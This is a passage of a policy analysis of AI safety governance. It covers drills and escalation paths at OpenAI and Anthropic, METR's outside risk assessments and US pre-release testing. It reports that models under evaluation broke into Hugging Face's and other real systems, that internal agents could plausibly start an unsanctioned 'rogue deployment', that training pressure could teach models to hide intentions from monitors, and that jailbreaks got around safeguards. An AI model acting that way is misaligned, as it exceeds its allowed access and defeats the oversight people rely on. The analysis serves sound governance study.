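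This channel is only for breaches of the policy, though. If a model does something alarming without anyone breaching the policy, the policy sets no deadline for telling the chief executive. Its closest equivalent is a publication deadline, which gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Neither company has published anything like the US nuclear regulator's table, which matches grades of finding to fixed responses.

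### What became of the drills

Under OpenAI's beta framework, the advisory group was to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could build "muscle memory" and work out good default responses to foreseeable emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to know how its response would hold up against the pressures of its own business and culture. This aim was unusually candid, and it addresses the problem Karnofsky later described at Anthropic, where commercial consequences weighed on safety verdicts. The commitment was weak, because the minimum was only a recommendation and the leadership had the final say on it.

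OpenAI's provision for safety drills lasted sixteen months. In the change log of the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it had decided to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. The log does not record whether OpenAI had held any drills by then, or what it had learned from them. The May 2026 governance framework does not restore the drills, but provides for a review after an incident "if needed".

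A company short of safety staff might reasonably replace its annual emergency drill with red-teaming. Red-teaming runs all year and produces many results about filters that attackers really do get around, while the drill produces one result about an emergency that may never come. However, red-teaming tests the safeguards, not how staff would respond in an emergency.

Anthropic was quieter about dropping its 2025 commitment to hold exercises. None of the eight governance measures in its current policy is such an exercise. Anthropic probably removed the clause when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention the removal. As of May 2026, its web page of policy changes had no entry about an exercise or its results. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but has no reason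 to ask about an exercise the policy no longer requires.

Both companies may still rehearse their escalation paths in private. Their boards may learn from those rehearsals, but legislators and other developers who are copying the paths would not.

### The government's exercises of 2024

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in public. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through their response to an invented event. At the first, held in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, more than fifty specialists from federal agencies and companies spent four hours working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. They focused on how they would share information and coordinate. The second, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a training data supplier, set the incident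 in the financial sector. About 150 people from government, industry and foreign agencies took part across the two exercises.

CISA used the June exercise to help draft the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* and the September exercise to refine it. The playbook, which is voluntary, came out in January 2025. It has checklists of what a company should tell the agency about an incident or a newly found weakness, and it explains what the agency will do with the information.

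This counts as a pilot because CISA tested a draft on the people who would use it and revised it before publishing. The pilot was limited, because the participants were volunteers and rehearsed only cooperation between organisations. It did not test whether a company's own leaders would hear of a problem in time or agree to shut down a profitable model. CISA published the aims and the outcome but no measurements, such as how long a warning took to reach the right agency, so readers of the playbook cannot tell how much better the September draft worked than the June one.

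### Ten days in July

OpenAI's procedures had an unplanned test in July 2026, when models it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives several of the dates below. The others come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Tom's Hardware.

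| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | Weekend of the intrusion |
| 16 | Hugging Face, which has told law enforcement, announces an attack by unknown AI agents; OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it is affected |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks for help revoking Hugging Face credentials, hears that Hugging Face has already done so, and realises that the two incidents are one |
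| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about eight days to notice the attack on its own systems and one more to connect it with Hugging Face. It then went public within a day. Most of the delay was in detection, which happens before a written escalation path begins. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), there were even earlier signals. A better-rehearsed advisory group could have done little in July about a warning nobody had recognised, although it might have made better use of the earlier signals.

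The notice to Hugging Face came too late to protect it. Hugging Face had found the intruder, stopped it and revoked the credentials before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. The dates also do not include when the advisory group met or when the chief executive and the board heard about the incident, so they are weak evidence about whether the internal steps in OpenAI's framework worked.

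OpenAI's announcement gave only a basic overview, and by July 24 executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more detail (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had released a technical report by August 26, five weeks after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. This suggests that OpenAI was not alone in detecting such breaches slowly.

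OpenAI also halted some work that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended many other projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. It was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. Halting work counts in OpenAI's favour, but it had to do so before it had finished the rules for that situation.

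It was also unclear who staffed the first step of the path. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the 2023 rules, that team would have written the monthly reports and managed the drills.

### A deadline for disclosure

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process OpenAI announced on September 16 for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, usually complex ones involving other companies, will take longer. Employees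 who disagree with a decision to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

These are the most specific time limits in either company's published procedures. They would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which belonged on the slow track because it was complex and involved another company. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases but has not committed to doing so.

The limits also cover only the last stage before publication. OpenAI published six incidents alongside the new process, and Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI did not notice the October incident until more than four months after it happened. A six-day limit on publication would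 not shorten that delay.

OpenAI calls the process voluntary and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, so it is a pilot with one participant. Other companies could learn a good deal from it if OpenAI also reported how many cases employees flagged, how many the reviewers rejected and how many of those rejections senior leaders overturned. A list of published incidents, like a list of false alarms, leaves out the cases that someone wrongly set aside.

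### A drill that produces numbers

Heron's company, the invented developer with the 60 percent mark, could measure its own escalation path in a few days. Its ordinary deadlines of five and ten working days are too slow for an emergency, so suppose it has written a faster set. Someone who notices a problem must tell the safety lead within an hour. The committee then has six hours to make a recommendation, which must reach the chief executive within another hour. The chief executive has four hours to decide, and someone must tell any affected outsider within two hours of the decision.

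One Tuesday in March, the organisers put a false entry in the monitoring logs showing that Heron, while working on an internal task, logged in to a customer's server with a password that nobody gave it. Only the organisers and the chair of the board know that the entry is false. One organiser plays the customer, and another stands ready to intercept any shutdown order before engineers carry it out. The organisers repeat the exercise in June with a different false entry.

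| Step | Limit | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer notices the entry | none | 26 hours | 5 hours |
| The safety lead hears | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The committee makes a recommendation | 6 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| The chief executive hears | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The chief executive decides | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| The customer hears | 2 hours | skipped | 1 hour |

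In March the warning took 20 hours to get from the engineer to the chief executive, when the limit was eight. For 14 of those hours the committee was waiting for its chair, who was on a flight and had no deputy. Nobody told the customer, because the rules did not assign anyone to do it. The chief executive at first kept Heron running under closer watch, but reversed the decision three hours later when the head of security, whom the committee had not consulted, pointed out that the password still worked.

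A reversal may be a good sign that the path can correct a mistake, or it may mean that the decider did not get the essential facts, as happened here. The company therefore appoints a deputy chair, adds the head of security to the committee and makes one named person responsible for calling customers. In June the warning reaches the chief executive in six hours, nobody skips a step and the first decision stands.

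The missing deputy was a clear fault, and one drill was enough to find it. The company should be more cautious in interpreting the improvement from 20 hours to six, because staff who had been through the March drill may have half expected another, and the June scenario may have been easier. Neither drill tested the shutdown itself, since the organisers would have intercepted the order.

The longest step in the March column was noticing the false entry, which has no time limit. It took 26 of the 46 hours that passed before the chief executive heard about the entry. If the organisers had started in the usual way, by phoning the safety lead with an invented emergency, they would have discovered the missing deputy but not the longer delay in noticing the problem.

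## METR's trials of outside risk assessment in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own escalation paths and mostly judge for themselves how well these work. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks, has been testing an alternative in which outsiders examine a company's private evidence and publish their own view of the risk. It ran two trials in 2026, the first with four companies and the second with Anthropic alone. How much the public learned depended heavily on the terms each company agreed to.

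METR does not accept payment for this work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* records around $71 million in funding commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't need fees from the companies, though it still depends on their cooperation to do the work.

### A practice run in 2025

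In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether Anthropic's models, acting on their own, might do something that later contributed to a catastrophe. They called the report practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on August 20 Anthropic gave a small METR team both the full draft and the version it planned to publish, so the team could see what the public version would leave out. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text that people monitor.

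Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake was apparently honest, and Anthropic found it only because an outsider asked a specific question.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what Anthropic's staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence.

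An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, some of them new. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its own report. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. It recommended summarizing one redacted passage, about how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, and Anthropic added some details. These terms were generous in practice, but they relied on goodwill because METR had no formal protection if Anthropic disliked a conclusion.

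### Four companies and one public report

The pilot that began in February 2026 was larger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and the process had four steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
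2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a single public report, which it released on May 19.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

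The pilot assessed whole companies, whereas most earlier outside evaluations, like the US government's voluntary testing, looked at individual models around the time of release. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls periodic company-wide assessment much more promising for risks from models that pursue goals of their own. Staff may use a model for months before its release, and some models are never released, so an assessment tied to release would come too late or never happen.

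The participants had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits based on their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to get approval for reports, so this term made it more independent. The other terms were weaker, and METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

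Under the pilot's weakest term, a company could leave for any reason before it had approved the release of any of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four known participants started the pilot and left.

Letting companies withdraw silently can badly distort the results, because companies with bad findings have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose ten companies enter a similar exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. The public report then covers eight companies, and the share with serious problems appears to be 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent. METR could reduce the distortion without naming any company by publishing how many started and how many finished.

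Letting companies leave silently was defensible in the first round. The process had no established template, and a company that did not know what METR would find might have refused to join if leaving meant public embarrassment. The case is much weaker for a second or third round, when companies know what they are agreeing to.

Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It removed some details that supported its main claims and did not tell readers where it had done so.

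METR acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

Each of these choices is defensible, but all of them favour the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably had the biggest downside. Four developers had gone through the same procedure in the same month, so comparing them was a rare chance to learn whose safety practices work better. A legislator would want to know this when deciding which practice to require.

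### A second round with one company

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. On August 12 it began a narrower exercise, which covered only Anthropic and focused mainly on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The exercise led to the finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and to METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

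According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The article adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR still got more access than it expected.

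In the second round, METR examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth than it had in the spring pilot, but it had fewer ways to check the information. Its staff could run the models during the pilot, whereas in the second round they mostly worked from Anthropic's own scores and records. If Anthropic had measured something badly, METR would have had to notice this from the numbers.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

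Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa reports, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other companies. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. A description of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. Either motive could lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular deletion.

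The redactions did more damage because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers lose little by relying on a summary of clear evidence, but when the evidence is ambiguous, much of the finding consists of the assessor's judgment, and readers cannot form a different one without seeing the evidence. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

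### New terms in October

On October 15, two weeks before the second round ended, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the six employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

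Anthropic gave up any right to veto what this team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

| Round | Access | Veto | Redaction | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
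| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, August to October 2025 | Full draft, internal documents, answers from staff | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication but changed nothing | Small; METR commented on them publicly | No exit clause mentioned |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Best internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | None over the public report | Any non-public information; METR noted only what it thought highly relevant | Silent, until a company approved disclosure |
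| Study of Anthropic's pace of research, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews; no use of unreleased models | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Anthropic could decline individual requests |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, terms announced October 2026 | Office space, equipment and internal tools for six people | None | Only in categories set in advance; METR may comment | Voluntary arrangement |

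The clearest improvement was that METR kept control of its conclusions, without a company veto, in both of its 2026 exercises. Anthropic has now put this principle into its terms for the embedded team. But older terms that gave Anthropic more control still applied to some smaller pieces of work. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR signed off on the final text. Five days after the October announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic had held a right to veto their review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Readers in autumn 2026 therefore had to check the terms disclosed in each METR publication to learn how independent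 it was.

Public access to the evidence got worse over the same year. Anthropic's redactions were minor in 2025 but covered most of the key material in November 2026. This is partly because evidence about how fast a company is improving its models involves trade secrets. Still, the public saw the least evidence on the question where an independent reading would have been most valuable.

METR now routinely begins its assessments by stating what the company was allowed to redact and whether the redactions affected the conclusions. In May 2026, after finding the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's first risk report, it also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both reviews keeps a mistake on the record even after the company corrects it.

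It is too early to tell how much the October terms will help. Anthropic was still allowed to redact any non-public information from the assessment METR published on November 5. Under the narrower categories, a similar study could have much the same gaps if evidence about the pace of research counts as a detail of how the models are built.

None of these rounds showed how a company would respond to a seriously damaging verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low in October 2025, in May 2026 and again in November. It criticised the company's evidence and disputed whether a threshold had been crossed, but it never told a developer that its models were too dangerous to keep using. A developer has little reason to break a promise not to veto when the assessor's main conclusion is reassuring.

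### Who chooses the reviewer

With its October terms, Anthropic also published its criteria for choosing reviewers in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and for independence, so reviewers should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

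METR easily passes the test on equity and payment. Operational dependence is harder to judge, because an organisation whose main work is assessing a few companies depends on those companies for access. Such a rule should prevent effects like the restraint METR described after the spring pilot.

In the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that under those rules METR would probably have to recuse itself. The comparison is fair, but similar rules would be hard to apply to AI soon. Accountancy is a large profession, while few people know how to assess a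 frontier model, and many of them know one another.

One remedy is for someone other than the company's managers to order the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order reviews of risk reports since April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the trust did not order one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time at the latest. METR still reviewed two sections of the August report under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

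The trust's power would matter most in a year when managers did not want a review. It would be more useful if the trust also picked the reviewer and set the redaction terms, because a company that controls both can comply with a request for review and still avoid most unwelcome findings.

### Evidence first, or audits now

METR's difficulties raise the question of whether governments should make outside audits compulsory instead of relying on volunteers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that much of the talk about auditing is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted method for checking it, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.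 Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

An auditor in this position could confirm that a company had run its tests, but not that passing them meant the model was safe. A rule requiring such audits might then entrench today's tests.

Cotra wants outside investigators to start by working more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail what their competitors do, which is legally and socially difficult for them to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate about standards. The public could also judge the investigators themselves, making it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one. Shared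 technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, would come later.

Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach as an example of good practice. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. The November assessment came six weeks after Cotra's article and fell well short of that standard. METR had wanted to produce evidence and spent eleven weeks collecting it, but Anthropic decided how much of it the public would see.

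That outcome is the best argument for binding rules now. If good standards depend on published evidence, and companies control what is published, then companies may be able to delay standards for as long as they like. Gyges mainly objects to METR's role because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Cotra also reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. If they are right, there may not be time for a long scientific phase that depends on companies' consent.

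The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a legislature can make access compulsory without deciding what counts as safe. It could require the largest developers to admit a qualified assessor, forbid them to end the arrangement without disclosing it, and let a third party settle disputes over redactions. The assessor would then produce the evidence Cotra wants, on terms the company could not withdraw. But staff may speak less freely to an assessor the law requires than to one their company invited, and more people would have access to secrets that could be stolen.

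Some claims are also definite enough to audit today. Anyone with the survey forms could have found the miscounted answer. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and noticed that Anthropic expressed more confidence in the public one, which required no theory of catastrophic risk.

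## The US government's voluntary pre-release testing

Unlike METR, which has to negotiate for access to a company's models, a government can require it, but the US government started by asking. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Less than two years later, officials were influencing which models the public could use and when, although the arrangement was still officially voluntary.

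### Tests without consequences

The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, measuring how well each model could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. They published joint reports in November and December 2024, each after the model's release. The American testers also tested Claude's safeguards and got around most of them with publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

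Anthropic did not have to act on this result. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgment of whether a model was safe to release.

The exercise was therefore close to a shadow run. When the US institute announced the agreements, it did not specify a pass mark, a minimum testing period or a date for deciding whether to keep the arrangement.

### An order with a 30-day ceiling

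In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models. According to PPC Land (2026), the order's structure closely resembles that of a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, sets out the main provisions. Federal agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary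 system for early government access* (2026) reports that the agencies had 60 days to design the framework.

The National Security Agency administers the benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In 2024 a standards office published its findings, so the public could learn something from each test, but it may learn nothing from tests that use a classified benchmark.

The 30-day limit came out of a political dispute. Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump cancelled that month's planned signing because he disliked the text and did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Neither account mentions evidence that testers can finish in 30 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could hand over a model two days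 before release and still be within the limit.

Testers could easily check the 30-day figure by recording the day on which they find each serious problem. Suppose they find twenty problems in their first ten models. If nineteen turn up by day 15, 30 days is plenty. If six turn up in the last three days, the testers are probably running out of time and missing others. The government would have to publish only the dates, which would reveal little about the problems.

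Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The order ruled this out, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Two releases in June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. Export controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not readily check each user's nationality. They returned on July 1, after 19 days.

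On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

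CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported later that month that officials had also begun deciding which organisations got early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves through their own cybersecurity programmes.

All this happened before the agencies' early August deadline for designing the voluntary framework. The government was influencing releases before it had finished even a provisional rule. Officials could have used the two June cases to improve the design, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

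### A secret framework and a public promise

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House shared high-level details with a few technology companies. Advocacy groups wrote an open letter asking for the parameters of the review process, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under freedom-of-information law. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

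*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what outsiders do not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to the text and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last of these could affect the quality of testing. Britain's institute did part of the work in 2024, and the European Commission announced its own agreement on access to Mythos the day before Trump signed the order.

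On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made public promises of their own by signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

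CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump and the executives called the commitment "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could make the commitment more than self-policing, but METR's experience with Anthropic shows that much depends on who chooses the auditor and who controls the redactions.

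The public could therefore read the promises that no one can enforce, but not the framework that might delay a launch.

| Step | What was written down | What was tested | Who could see the results | Evaluation or end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Access before and after release | Biology, cyber and software abilities; some safeguards | The companies, the institutes and, through joint reports, the public | None announced |
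| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; no licensing | Cyber abilities, on a classified benchmark | The government; what developers see is not public | 60 days to design the framework; no public date for reviewing it |
| Export controls, June 12 | Restrictions on two Anthropic models | No public test results | Not public | None announced; access returned after 19 days |
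| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI's statement that the government had requested a limited preview | OpenAI showed officials the models' capabilities; any tests are not public | Not public | None announced; green light after 12 days |
| Joint Commitment, September 29 | Four layers of company controls | No trial reported beforehand | Depends on what companies and auditors publish | None reported |

### Licensing in practice

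Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In the article he calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and he explains why at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Conner argues that the government now acts like a licensing authority by setting the standards for models and deciding who gets them early and when the public can have them. He concedes that no single step created this system. The June 12 action served as a threat because every other developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request that was formally voluntary.

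The charge came from the right as well as from Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already concluded on June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme was really compulsory pre-approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without a clear rule.

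OpenAI acted as though it needed government approval for its launch. It had planned an open launch, restricted it when officials asked and expanded it once they agreed. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, which may be formally right, since the order created no duty to obtain approval.

It is less certain whether an unwilling company would have to do the same. The evidence consists of one company that complied and another, Anthropic, that the government had restricted. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, so its competitors could not be sure whether the government was reacting to the model or to the company. They may have decided not to risk being restricted themselves.

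A formal licence would at least give developers published criteria, and probably a deadline and a right of appeal. Axios described the government's approach in June as a "shadow AI policy" made up of case-by-case interventions. Under such a policy, developers have to guess what officials want, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Conner worries that an administration could favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested.

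### The case for speed and secrecy

The best defence of the government's haste is that the danger had already arrived. To make a federal rule, officials ordinarily have to publish a draft and consider public comments, which can take a year or more. By then a model like Mythos would have several successors. Conner accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and says the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

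Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Skipping public comment saves time, but it removes an easy test of the wording, like the one that exposed the ambiguity in Anthropic's February definition of automated research. Nobody outside a small group can check the definition of a covered frontier model.

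If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't explain why the public may not know which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision. The government could disclose those details without revealing the test questions.

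Urgency is also a reason to set an end date, because officials who have to act before they have good evidence should revisit the decision once they have it. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Each restriction would have to pass a review, whereas in June the government could decide for itself when to lift one.

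Critics disagree about whether the trial was too restrictive or too weak. Stratfor warned that restricting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had most of the structure a workable system would need, and that its main fault was leaving participation voluntary. A record of how many problems the tests found and how many days of delay they caused would help to settle this argument, but the government has not published one.

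### Proposals for federal law

By November the debate had moved to Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were looking for the best way to legislate quickly. The proposals differ in how much piloting they call for first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself in a loop), and pacing the frontier of AI. He wants companies to start on these before the law takes effect. Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps, which he hopes "to formalize over time".

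Experience with the five is very uneven. Anthropic has published several risk reports, but its embedded evaluators had been working for only weeks when Amodei wrote, and the closest it has come to a trial of pacing is the six-week delay of its newest model.

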